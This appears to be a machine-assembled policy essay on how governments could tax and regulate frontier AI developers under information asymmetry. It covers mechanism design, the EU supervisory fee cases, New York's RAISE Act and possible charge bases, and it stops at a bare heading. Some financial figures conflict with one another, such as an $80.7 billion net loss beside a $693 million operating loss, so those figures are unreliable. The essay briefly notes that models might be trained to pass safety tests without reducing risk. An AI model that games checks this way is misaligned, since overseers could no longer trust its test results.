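# Designing fees, levies and conditional rules for frontier AI developers when governments lack information

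## What a regulator needs to know and what it cannot see

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They need computing power, or compute, to train and run these models. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. They count training data in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and developers usually bill customers by the token. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 240 billion tokens and that of Meta's later Llama 3 at 15 trillion.

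Governments can act on frontier AI developers through levies and conditional rules. A levy is any compulsory payment to government, such as a sum per FLOP, per token or per dollar of revenue. A conditional rule imposes a duty or a higher levy rate when a measurable event, the trigger, occurs. For example, a company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute might have to test it before release. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have already approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies.

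By late 2026 outsiders could see more of the industry's finances than before, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts to list on Nasdaq. It raised a record $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI, still private, had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to press reports of figures from an investor presentation. The two revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Profit is even less clear. For the first half of the year Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7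 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and, on its own adjusted accounting, an operating profit of $1.6 billion, all quoted from The Register in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, come to about $895.4 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

None of these totals would tell a regulator what another month of safety testing costs, or how much harm it prevents.

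### If the regulator knew everything

A regulator with full information can set a corrective tax equal to the marginal harm, which is the damage that one more unit of an activity does to other people. Arthur Pigou described this approach in 1920. Suppose each unit of risk left in a released model does $10 million of expected harm, and the regulator charges the developer that amount per unit (the numbers in this section's examples are illustrative). Each developer will remove risk until removing another unit would cost more than the tax. A developer that can remove a first unit for $3 million, a second for $6 million, a third for $9 million and a fourth for $12 million will remove three and pay the tax on the rest. A rival whose first unit costs $7 million to remove and whose second costs $14 million will remove one.

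Let $C_i(s)$ be what developer $i$ spends to remove $s$ units of risk from an initial $R$, let $D(R-s)$ be the harm from the risk that remains, and let $t$ be the tax per unit remaining. The developer minimises $C_i(s) + t(R-s)$, so it removes risk until $C_i'(s) = t$. The public wants to minimise $C_i(s) + D(R-s)$, which requires $C_i'(s) = D'(R-s)$. These conditions match when $t = D'(R-s)$. Since every developer ends up at the same marginal cost, reallocating safety work among them could not remove the same amount of risk for less money.

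This regulator needed a figure for the harm per unit of risk and a way to measure risk. It did not need to know the developers' costs, as long as every unit of risk does equal harm. If the harm per unit grows with the amount of risk already present, the right rate depends on how much risk the developers will remove. That depends on their costs, so the regulator would need to know those too.

### Four things it does not know

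**The cost of making models safer.** Extra testing, later release dates, refusals that annoy paying customers and engineers taken off product work all cost money, and only the developer can add up the total. Suppose one developer, Alder, can add a unit of safety for 4, another, Birch, can add it for 8, and the unit prevents 10 of harm. Under a tax of 10, both would add it without having to report their costs. The problem arises if the government wants to reduce the burden by offering a credit against the levy to any developer that does the work, and asks each how large the credit must be. Birch truthfully says 8. Alder also says 8, because the regulator cannot tell it apart from Birch. Neither asks for more, because the regulator knows that costs in the industry stop at 8. The extra 4 that Alder receives is its information rent, the profit a company keeps because the regulator cannot observe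 what kind of company it is. Developers have a similar reason to overstate their costs when a regulator consults them before setting a safety standard, since a high claimed cost argues for a softer standard.

The regulator could disregard claims of higher costs and fix the credit at 4. Alder would still do the work, but the credit would only just cover its costs. Birch would decline, and 10 of harm would occur that could have been prevented for 8. If the regulator counts only harm prevented minus credit paid, a credit of 8 gains the public 2 from every developer, while a credit of 4 gains 6 from each developer like Alder and nothing from each one like Birch. The lower credit is therefore better for the public if more than a third of developers are like Alder. A regulator that values a dollar of company profit as highly as a dollar of public money would pay 8 whatever the mix of developers,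 because it would count the rent as a transfer rather than a loss.

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved the general problem of regulating a monopoly whose prices and subsidies depend on the costs it reports. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version with two possible costs. To deter the low-cost firm from exaggerating its cost, the regulator must leave it at least as much profit as the high-cost firm gets, plus the gap in unit cost multiplied by the quantity required of the high-cost firm. For Alder, that is 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. The regulator can reduce this profit by requiring less from any firm that claims a cost of 8, and menus that reveal costs build on this.

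Companies do not always gain by exaggerating their costs. Armstrong and Sappington also describe firms in which low running costs go with high fixed costs. Such a firm cannot overstate its running costs without understating its fixed ones, and if the gap in fixed costs falls within a middle range, it gains nothing by misreporting either. A developer with an expensive safety laboratory and cheap testing per model might fit this description, but that is a guess only the developers could confirm.

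**Customer demand.** A regulator that does not know how customers react to prices cannot predict whether a given charge per token will cut use by 2% or by 20%, how much money it will raise, or how much of the charge customers will end up paying. However, Armstrong and Sappington show that not knowing demand need not leave the regulator worse off if it knows a monopoly's costs and each further unit costs the firm at least as much as the last. In the simplest case, the regulator orders the firm to sell at marginal cost and pays its fixed costs, whatever the demand. If marginal cost falls as output grows, the regulator often has to settle for a single price and payment that do not vary with demand.

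This result offers little reassurance about AI. It assumes a regulator that knows the firm's costs, sets its price and can pay it, and a government that taxes tokens typically does none of those things. The result can also fail when the monopoly faces an unregulated rival. Public accounts leave gaps too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic's amended filing gave no detail on how much revenue comes from distillation, in which other developers use a model's outputs to train their own. The companies also have imperfect knowledge of their own customers. OpenAI's quarterly performance ran nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

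**Competitive position.** The effect of a charge on one developer depends on how close its rivals are and how quickly customers would switch. Developers also have business ties with one another. Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, quoted by Tsai, notes that much of Anthropic's computing power relies on customers who are also competitors. A regulator that misreads these ties may burden the wrong company or even reduce safety.

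*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models that last possibility. A general-purpose developer builds a model with some level of performance and safety, specialist companies in three fields decide whether to refine it, and the regulator may set a minimum safety level for either side. A minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three fields less safe than having no rule at all. This may be because the general-purpose developer leaves safety work to its customers once the law requires them to do it. A minimum for the general-purpose developer alone raised safety slightly in all three fields. Minimums for both kept that gain and also raised the safety of the least safe specialist. These are results from a model, and no government has tested them, but they show that a rule calibrated to one company's costs can fail because of how another company responds.

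**The probability and size of harm.** A regulator that misjudges these will set the tax at the wrong rate. Suppose it believes that a unit of risk does 6 of harm when it does 10. At a tax of 6, Alder still adds its unit of safety, but Birch saves 2 by paying the tax instead, and the harm of 10 is not prevented. At a tax of 20, developers would spend up to 20 to prevent a harm of 10. Faivre and Cen accept that a corrective rate should approximate the marginal external cost and that governments often struggle to estimate it. They reply that a government can set a low rate and still collect revenue. Their reply is fair if the tax is meant to fund supervision, but poor if it is meant to make a company hold back a dangerous model, because a rate that is too low won't do that.

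### Hidden traits, hidden actions and shared ignorance

Alder has its cost of 4 before any rule exists. Economists call a hidden characteristic like this the company's type, and they call the problem it causes adverse selection. Moral hazard is the problem caused by hidden actions, such as how hard a company's managers work at something once the rule is in force. After Anthropic's Nasdaq listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "double- and triple-checking" of its systems and said the company would take as long as necessary over training and release, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outsiders can see when a model is released but cannot easily tell whether the company took those checks seriously.

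The distinction matters because a regulator can deal with a hidden type by offering terms that only one kind of company would want, but to deal with a hidden action it has to inspect the work or tie money to results. Often it faces both problems at once. In a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole that Armstrong and Sappington summarise, the regulator observes a firm's final unit cost but cannot tell how much effort the firm needed to reach it, so a low cost may reflect hard work or an easy starting point.

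Neither remedy helps when the developer also lacks the information. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced systems could produce outputs that "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). A company can give that warning in good faith without knowing how often the behaviour will occur or how much harm it will cause, and no payment scheme can get it to disclose what it does not know.

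Even if a regulator and a company start out equally uninformed, the company may learn faster. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models how to regulate a technology while its harms are still uncertain. In the model, the company learns about harms and benefits as it scales up, for instance by using more compute in training. The regulator in the basic version learns nothing, which is meant to represent a short run in which companies learn faster than governments. A rule written at the start can therefore end up governing a company that knows much more than its regulator.

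*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes private information from another source of uncertainty, the sampling noise in test results. A regulator that judges a model from the outside sees its behaviour on a finite sample, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on the next. More testing reduces this noise even when the company has nothing to hide.

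### Designing the question

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) treats the regulator as a leader and the AI company as a follower. The regulator commits to a rule and the company picks its best response, so the regulator should choose the rule with that response in mind. Mechanism design deals with the case where the response depends on something the regulator cannot see. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into outcomes (Nobel Prize, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, 2007). Examples include an auction and a levy whose rate depends on what a company reports.

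A workable mechanism has to meet two conditions. Incentive compatibility means each company does best by telling the truth or by picking the option meant for it. The participation constraint means each company the regulator wants to keep must prefer the scheme to leaving, relocating or closing. Singh and colleagues also use the second condition to screen providers. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that only a provider that meets the standard can expect to earn its fee back, which leads unsafe providers to choose not to enter.

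There are endless possible mechanisms, such as questionnaires, auctions and rounds of negotiation, but a designer doesn't need to search through them all. Under the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard formulated in 1973 and Roger Myerson and others extended, any outcome a mechanism can reach when each company plays its best can also be reached by asking companies to report their types truthfully. The regulator can replace the mechanism with the question "what is your type?" and a promise to treat each answer exactly as the old mechanism would have treated the message that type would have sent. A company that lies then gets what it would have got by sending another type's message under the old rules. It could have done that before and chose not to, so it has no reason to lie now.

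If the regulator requires the full unit of safety from Birch, it must leave Alder a rent of at least 4, however it designs its questions. Some losses from private information are unavoidable. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. No mechanism that both would join voluntarily can secure every sale in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does. In the standard example, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best achievable scheme produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

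The principle also assumes that the regulator will keep its promise after it hears the company's answer. A company will not admit to low costs this year if it expects a tougher rate next year as a result. The usual models also let the regulator make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, an assumption that Armstrong and Sappington say economists adopt more for technical convenience than for realism. It looks especially unrealistic for a company worth about $2 trillion, Anthropic's approximate value on its first day of trading according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

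Within these limits, a designer does best to settle the charge's purpose and legal form first, because a charge that only funds supervision needs no estimate of harm. The next steps are to choose a quantity to measure, decide whether to price or limit it, and set the rate with demand and market power in mind. The designer can then see which private facts are worth paying for, design menus, account for rivals, and decide what to audit. Conditions on training and release come next because they depend on all these choices. The procedure for revising rates and limits comes last, but it must be in place before developers have learned much that the regulator has not.

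## Deciding what the charge is for and what legal form it takes

Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI. A corrective tax, of the kind Pigou described, reduces harm by charging those who cause it. A redistributive tax moves money from those who profit from AI to those who bear the costs, such as residents near data centres whose electricity bills have gone up. An oversight levy pays for the staff, testing and audits that a safety law needs.

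To set a corrective tax, the government has to estimate harm. To redistribute, it has to know who gained, who lost and roughly how much. To fund an oversight office, it needs to know the office's budget, which the office can report.

The purpose also affects what the government should charge for. Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax should fall on something close to the harm the company can reduce, while a redistributive one can fall on profits or revenue. An oversight levy can fall on whatever creates work for the supervisor, such as very large training runs. They add that one tax system can pursue all three aims, but doing so with a single rate is much harder.

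### Three purposes, three rates

Suppose a government puts a 10% tax on an activity worth $100 billion a year (the figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative). If companies and customers respond by cutting the activity by 2%, the tax raises $9.8 billion. If they cut it by 20%, the tax raises $8 billion. A finance ministry would prefer the 2% response, but a government that wanted less of the activity would prefer the 20% one.

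Now suppose the activity shrinks by 2% for every percentage point of tax. At a rate $\tau$ the base is $B(\tau) = 100(1 - 2\tau)$ billion dollars, and revenue is $100\tau(1 - 2\tau)$.

- An oversight office that costs $40 million a year needs a rate of about 0.04%.
- If each dollar of activity does 10 cents of harm to other people, the corrective rate is 10%, whatever the government's budget looks like.
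- A government that wants as much money as possible to redistribute would choose 25%, which raises $12.5 billion and halves the activity.

The highest of these rates is about 600 times the lowest, and they change for different reasons. If researchers revise the harm down to 3 cents, the corrective rate drops to 3% and the other two stay the same. If the office hires more inspectors, only the oversight rate changes.

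A government could set the corrective rate and spend some of the proceeds on oversight, but the inspectors' budget would then depend on the activity they are supposed to reduce. The US tobacco industry pays separate charges instead. Faivre and Cen point out that user fees on tobacco companies fund part of the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco regulation. They add that California's Proposition 56 raised tobacco taxes in 2016 and sent part of the money to public programmes, including prevention education in schools.

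The purposes of a charge are easy to confuse. Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the catastrophic and biological risks of very large models by taxing profits above some ordinary level, because the companies that gain most would pay. They concede that such a tax does not price any particular harm. A developer that halved its model's risk and earned the same profit would owe the same tax, so the tax is redistributive.

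A tax on profits would also miss some of its main targets at the moment. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a list of options from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The profits are going to companies that sell the infrastructure or distribute AI in their products. Five of those companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

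Some harms may be a bad fit for any tax. Faivre and Cen give privacy loss and discrimination as examples, since a price per violation implies that a company is allowed to commit as many violations as it can pay for. They also warn that a company may treat a tax as permission to keep causing harm, which matters most when money can't undo the harm.

### Taxes and fees in the United States

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation lets Congress pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority, and Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage of taxing AI over regulating it in other ways.

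The advantage is smaller for conditional rules. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision of a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy effect, and supporters then need 60 votes to keep it. A plain tax on compute would probably survive an objection, but a duty to test models before release probably would not. A tax that exempts developers who pass a safety test falls between the two, and its sponsors would have to argue that the exemption is mainly a budget measure.

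An agency needs authority from Congress to charge a fee, and the general fee statute gives it only limited authority. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), which concerned fees that the Federal Communications Commission charged cable companies to recover its costs, the Supreme Court read the statute as covering only the value of a service to the company that pays. It did so partly because a charge for benefits to the wider public starts to look like a tax. The statute is therefore a weak basis for charging developers for AI oversight, which mostly benefits other people.

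Congress can solve the problem with a specific statute. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Court upheld fees on pipeline operators that paid for the federal pipeline safety programme. Congress had told the Department of Transportation which measures, such as miles of pipe and revenue, it could use to divide the costs among operators. The Court held that, even if the charge was a tax, Congress didn't need to give more guidance than it would when delegating any other power. A federal fee on frontier developers could follow this model.

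Without a fee, oversight depends on annual appropriations. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Faivre and Cen. A levy would bring in steadier money if the statute earmarks it for oversight, since otherwise a later Congress can spend it on something else.

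### The EU's supervisory fee

Since 2023, the European Commission has charged very large online platforms and search engines a fee to recover the cost of supervising them under the EU's Digital Services Act. Each fee must be proportionate to the service's average monthly users in the EU and may not exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the preceding year (European Commission, 2023).

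The Commission can calculate the cost of supervision under this scheme without private information from the companies. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the chargeable cost for 2025 at €42.56 million. About half went on staff, equivalent to roughly 138 full-time employees, and the rest mainly on contractors, IT and outside expertise. The general EU budget paid a further €3.57 million for tasks the fee is not allowed to cover, such as general policy guidance and help with enforcement against smaller services.

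These costs were harder to forecast. The Commission had charged €58.2 million in advance for its 2025 work, according to europe.pub. That was about €15.6 million more than it spent, at least partly because it recruited staff late.

Dividing the bill led to lawsuits. Platforms counted their users in different ways, and some treated their figures as confidential. The Commission therefore estimated every service's users by the same method, using data from the outside firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers the platforms reported and asked for more information if it doubted them.

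The EU General Court rejected that objection in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). A proportionate fee depends on how large each service is relative to the others, so the Commission had good reason to count them all in the same way. The rules also list reported data, requested data and "any other information available" as alternatives, with no order of preference.

The Commission still lost because it had put the method in the wrong kind of legal act. It had attached the method to its implementing acts, the individual decisions that set each company's fee. The Digital Services Act requires the detailed method to be in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts after consulting national experts and that the European Parliament and the Council can block before it takes effect. The Commission argued that a very detailed method would need updating from year to year, but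 the judges replied that it had not shown its method was too detailed for a delegated act. Meta won a parallel case over Facebook and Instagram on the same day, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

Both companies still had to pay. The judges found no fault with the obligation itself and worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without money for supervision, so they kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. Meta expected a fee of about €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

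The Commission had two months and ten days to appeal. If it did not, the judgments became final around 20 November 2025, and it had until about 20 November 2026 to replace the decisions. But Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, that the Commission had made the new method a lower priority.

The rulings left open whether the Commission's use of third-party data is fair, as Tar and Newman (2025) report in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. The judges never reached TikTok's claim that the method discriminated between platforms, but they did settle that the Commission may use such data.

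For AI, the cap on the fee may matter more than the court cases, because a company with no net income has a cap of zero. If an AI office copied the EU formula and Anthropic had a full year like its loss-making first half of 2026, Anthropic would owe nothing. The office would then have to recover the cost of supervising Anthropic from profitable developers or from taxpayers.

### New York's RAISE Act

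New York has decided to charge frontier developers for oversight. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The department assesses developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. "Assess" here means to bill, though GovTech's report that the office "will assess large frontier developers" could be read as describing a safety evaluation. A developer that doesn't pay on time faces a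 penalty equal to the amount it owes. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day.

The section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on developers' shares does not specify what the shares are proportional to. They could depend on revenue, compute or the number of models, or every developer could pay the same amount. The act has a separate section on rulemaking, so the office that bills developers could fill this gap with a rule. It would be wise to publish a general method for calculating the shares before it sends the first bill.

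### Splitting a $40 million budget

Suppose an office with a budget of $40 million supervises six developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. It could charge them equally, by revenue, or by risk points that its own experts assign.

| Developer | Revenue | Risk points | Equal split | Split by revenue | Split by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40bn | 4 | $6.67m | $16.0m | $8.0m |
| B | $30bn | 6 | $6.67m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
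| C | $15bn | 2 | $6.67m | $6.0m | $4.0m |
| D | $10bn | 5 | $6.67m | $4.0m | $10.0m |
| E | $4bn | 2 | $6.67m | $1.6m | $4.0m |
| F | $1bn | 1 | $6.67m | $0.4m | $2.0m |

To split the charge equally, the office only needs a list of the companies that meet the definition. But an equal split is a heavy burden on small developers. F pays 0.67% of its revenue and A pays 0.017%, so a company of F's size has a strong reason to stay just outside the definition.

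To split the cost by revenue, the office needs all developers to prepare their accounts in the same way. Frontier developers do not yet do this for sales through cloud partners. Suppose $10 billion of A's revenue is the cloud partners' share of such sales, and A switches to reporting only the $30 billion it keeps. Its fee falls from $16 million to $13.3 million. The office still needs $40 million, so B's fee rises from $12 million to $13.3 million even though B's revenue has not changed, and the other four developers also pay more. This gives every developer a reason to challenge its rivals' figures, which could help the office find errors but could also involve it in lawsuits.

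The risk split requires facts about internal models and safety work that the developers know best, and each of them gains by looking safer than it is. It also gives developers a weaker incentive to reduce risk than it seems to. If B removes one of its six risk points, the total falls to 19 and B's fee drops to about $10.5 million, a saving of $1.5 million. If all six developers halve their risk, they would all pay less under a corrective tax, but under the risk split nobody's fee changes, because the shares are the same and the office still has to collect $40 million.

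The office could also bill for staff time, which requires no information from the developers. The European Commission already counts the working time its staff spend on chargeable supervision, so this is feasible. But a company that voluntarily reports a problem would then pay for the hours the office spends examining it.

If the fee is only meant to pay for the office, revenue seems the most practical of these measures. Auditors can check it, and it spares small developers. The office could then use its knowledge of risk to decide whom to inspect.

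### What US politicians have proposed

Most American proposals circulating in 2026 aim at redistribution. Faivre and Cen describe the first four measures in this table, and the last is New York's fee.

| Measure | Who would pay | Main purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Large AI companies, once, in stock | Redistribution | Bill introduced |
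| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Technology companies | Redistribution, with some money for environmental damage | Part of a policy roadmap |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | Not settled, with attention to data centres' energy use | Correction or revenue, depending on the design | Public call for a tax |
| Virginia's data-centre electricity tax | Data centres | Correction or revenue, depending on the rate | Approved by state lawmakers |
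| New York's RAISE Act assessments | Large frontier developers | Oversight | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |

Sanders's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, though he could reintroduce it. A one-time payment in stock would move wealth to the public, but it would not make the next risky model more expensive to release.

Some industry leaders also talk about redistribution. Dario Amodei has written about using taxes to share the gains if AI displaces workers, and a recent OpenAI policy paper revived Sam Altman's plan for a fund that would distribute gains from owning AI capital. Such plans would have little effect on the companies' decisions about safety.

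Ramzanali's 34 options are broader. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers that automate. The other five are general reforms, such as a value-added tax or higher taxes on capital gains. His stated aims include making data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and checking concentrated power. Judging by their titles, a water fee and a layoff tax look corrective, while a windfall profits tax and public ownership look redistributive. None of the titles mentions a fee for supervising frontier models, so New York's law is the closest American example of one.

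### Would a charge slow innovation?

Faivre and Cen acknowledge the main economic objection. A tax makes AI more expensive to build and adopt, which could reduce investment and slow the productivity growth that many economists expect from AI. Developers that stay in the country might fall behind foreign rivals. Others might move their work abroad, and that risk depends heavily on what the government taxes.

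How much this matters depends on the rate. The $40 million fee above is 0.04% of the six developers' revenue, and is very unlikely to make any of them cancel a project. The 10% tax in the earlier example, however, eliminates $20 billion of activity. Each dollar of that activity gave the companies and their customers less than 10 cents of net benefit, and 5 cents on average, so they lose about $1 billion on top of the tax they pay. If each dollar of activity does 10 cents of harm, the tax also prevents $2 billion of harm, for a net gain to society of $1 billion.

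But AI development also produces benefits that the developer is not paid for, such as ideas that other companies copy. If those are worth 6 cents per dollar of activity, the tax destroys another $1.2 billion of value and leaves society $0.2 billion worse off. The right rate is then 4%, the harm minus the unpaid benefit. So the objection can justify a lower rate, and if the unpaid benefits exceed the harm, it rules out a corrective tax on that activity. The objection is weaker against a tax on something more closely tied to harm than to innovation.

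Faivre and Cen reply that a government can still tax AI, but that these concerns call for careful, targeted taxes that it adjusts over time. That is reasonable, but a government can't tell whether a particular rate is too high until someone has estimated both the harm and the lost benefits.

Ramzanali's paper suggests another answer, that the present system is not neutral either. States exempt data centres from sales taxes, federal rules let companies write off equipment quickly, and about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. A company that replaces an employee with software therefore often reduces its tax bill as well as its wage bill. Ending some of these advantages would also raise the cost of AI, but by removing a subsidy, so anyone who objected that this would harm innovation would have to show that AI needs the subsidy.

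Lobbying may be the bigger practical problem. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and technical knowledge to win exemptions and narrow definitions, while the workers and residents who would benefit from the revenue are scattered and poorly organised. A tax could then remain costly for small developers but lose most of its effect on large ones.

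## Choosing what to measure and charge

Once a government has decided what a charge is for, it needs a charge base, the quantity the rate applies to. Faivre and Cen want a base that officials can verify from records. Small differences in the base can change how companies respond. A tax on a data centre's electricity use encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves from the grid encourages it to keep its demand predictable. Ohio's utilities commission already makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

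This table compares seven bases for a charge on frontier developers. The entries are rough judgements.

| Base | Link to harm | Who can verify it | Easiest way to shrink it | How easily it moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Weak | Chip makers, data-centre owners | Rent chips instead | Easily |
| Training compute | Fair for dangerous capabilities, but it drifts | Data-centre operators | Split runs, or do more of the work at the time of use | Easily |
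| Research compute | Fair, and it includes experiments | Data-centre operators, if they can tell research from customer service | Relabel research | Easily |
| Tokens sold | Fair for customers' misuse, none for internal use | Developers, and cloud providers in part | Divide text into fewer tokens | With difficulty, if the charge follows the customer |
| AI revenue | Same as tokens sold | Ordinary auditors | Bundle AI with other products | With difficulty, if the charge follows the customer |
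| Profit above a normal return | Weak | Tax authorities, with trouble | Pay a foreign affiliate for patents | Easily, on paper |
| Measured risk | Strong, if the tests are valid | Specialist evaluators | Train the model to pass the tests | With difficulty, if the charge covers every model sold in the country |

A levy on chips would fall largely on the wrong companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, reports that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing hardware in 2024 and rented what it used. It also reports that SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The owners would pass on some of the levy in their rental prices, but their many other customers would pay those prices as well. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

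Training compute is closer to the target, but the size of the charge depends on which training counts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A charge on final runs would have missed about 90% of this compute. A charge on all research compute would cover it, but the leader would then pay far more than a rival that learned from it what works and built a similar model at a fraction of the cost. That difference is reasonable if the harm comes from pushing the frontier forward, but hard to defend if the harm comes from having a dangerous model on the market.

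A token tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill is really a sales tax on AI revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a detailed case for such a tax in *Position*, as a surcharge on the tokens that customers buy. At a rate of 10%, a token priced at $1 would carry 10 cents of tax. They acknowledge that tokens are not a standard unit, because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the developer's tokenizer, the software that divides up text. But if a developer divides the same text into half as many tokens and charges twice as much for each, it owes the same percentage tax, whereas a fixed sum per token would bring in half as much. The percentage is therefore safer, though auditors would still have to check the bills.

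Neither base covers the AI agents that a developer runs for its own research, because the developer does not sell the tokens they use. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on purchased AI may lead customers to develop their own.

Measured risk is the measure most closely linked to harm, and a government could use it to grant relief instead of charging for it directly. Faivre and Cen describe a tax that falls when a model does well on set safety benchmarks, but they warn that a company might pass the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk. Scores are also hard to convert into money, because a model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests is not necessarily half as harmful as one that refuses 96%. For now, measured risk seems better suited to deciding who gets relief than to setting the whole charge.

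### Taxing equipment or its use

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes taxes on a stock from taxes on a flow. A company's chips are a stock, which exists even when nobody is using it, and the answers its models produce over a year are a flow. An annual tax on chips lowers the return on buying them, so companies buy fewer. A tax on AI services when people consume them raises money without reducing the return on investment in the same way.

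They also distinguish final consumers from businesses. Suppose a consumer pays $20 for a chatbot subscription and an accounting firm pays $100 for tokens used to prepare accounts (the figures in this section's examples are illustrative). With a 10% token tax collected like value-added tax (VAT), the developer adds $2 to the consumer's bill and $10 to the firm's. Only the firm can claim the tax back. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption for business use.

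A third distinction is between the normal return and rent. The normal return is the minimum profit investors need to make an investment, and rent is any profit above it. In principle, a government can tax rent heavily without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that would do this by letting companies deduct the full amount of an investment immediately but not deduct interest.

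Suppose a developer invests $100 million, its investors could earn 10% elsewhere, and the tax rate is 30%. The government refunds $30 million of the investment immediately and later takes 30% of whatever comes back. If $110 million comes back after a year, the government takes $33 million, which was worth $30 million at the start, so the tax has raised nothing and cost the developer nothing. If $130 million comes back, the government takes $39 million, which was worth about $35.5 million at the start, so it is about $5.5 million ahead.

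Korinek and Lockwood note that the tax only works if the government treats losses the same way as gains, which is hard in practice. If a developer spent $10 billion more in a quarter than it took in, the government would have to pay it a $3 billion refund under a 30% tax. Without refunds, the tax would take a share of the gains from successful projects and leave investors with the full cost of failed ones. High returns may also be payment for taking risks, and officials cannot easily tell that apart from rent.

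Under this scheme, a tax on compute is mainly for the distant future. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, so consumption taxes don't cover it. In a simple model of that economy, the best tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Until then, they would tax compute only if the government couldn't raise enough from consumption taxes. They do think the monopoly profits of companies that produce compute are a good thing to tax now, because those profits are rents.

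Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also considers the distinction between final users and equipment important. Its broader objection to compute taxes is that the arguments for them rest on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

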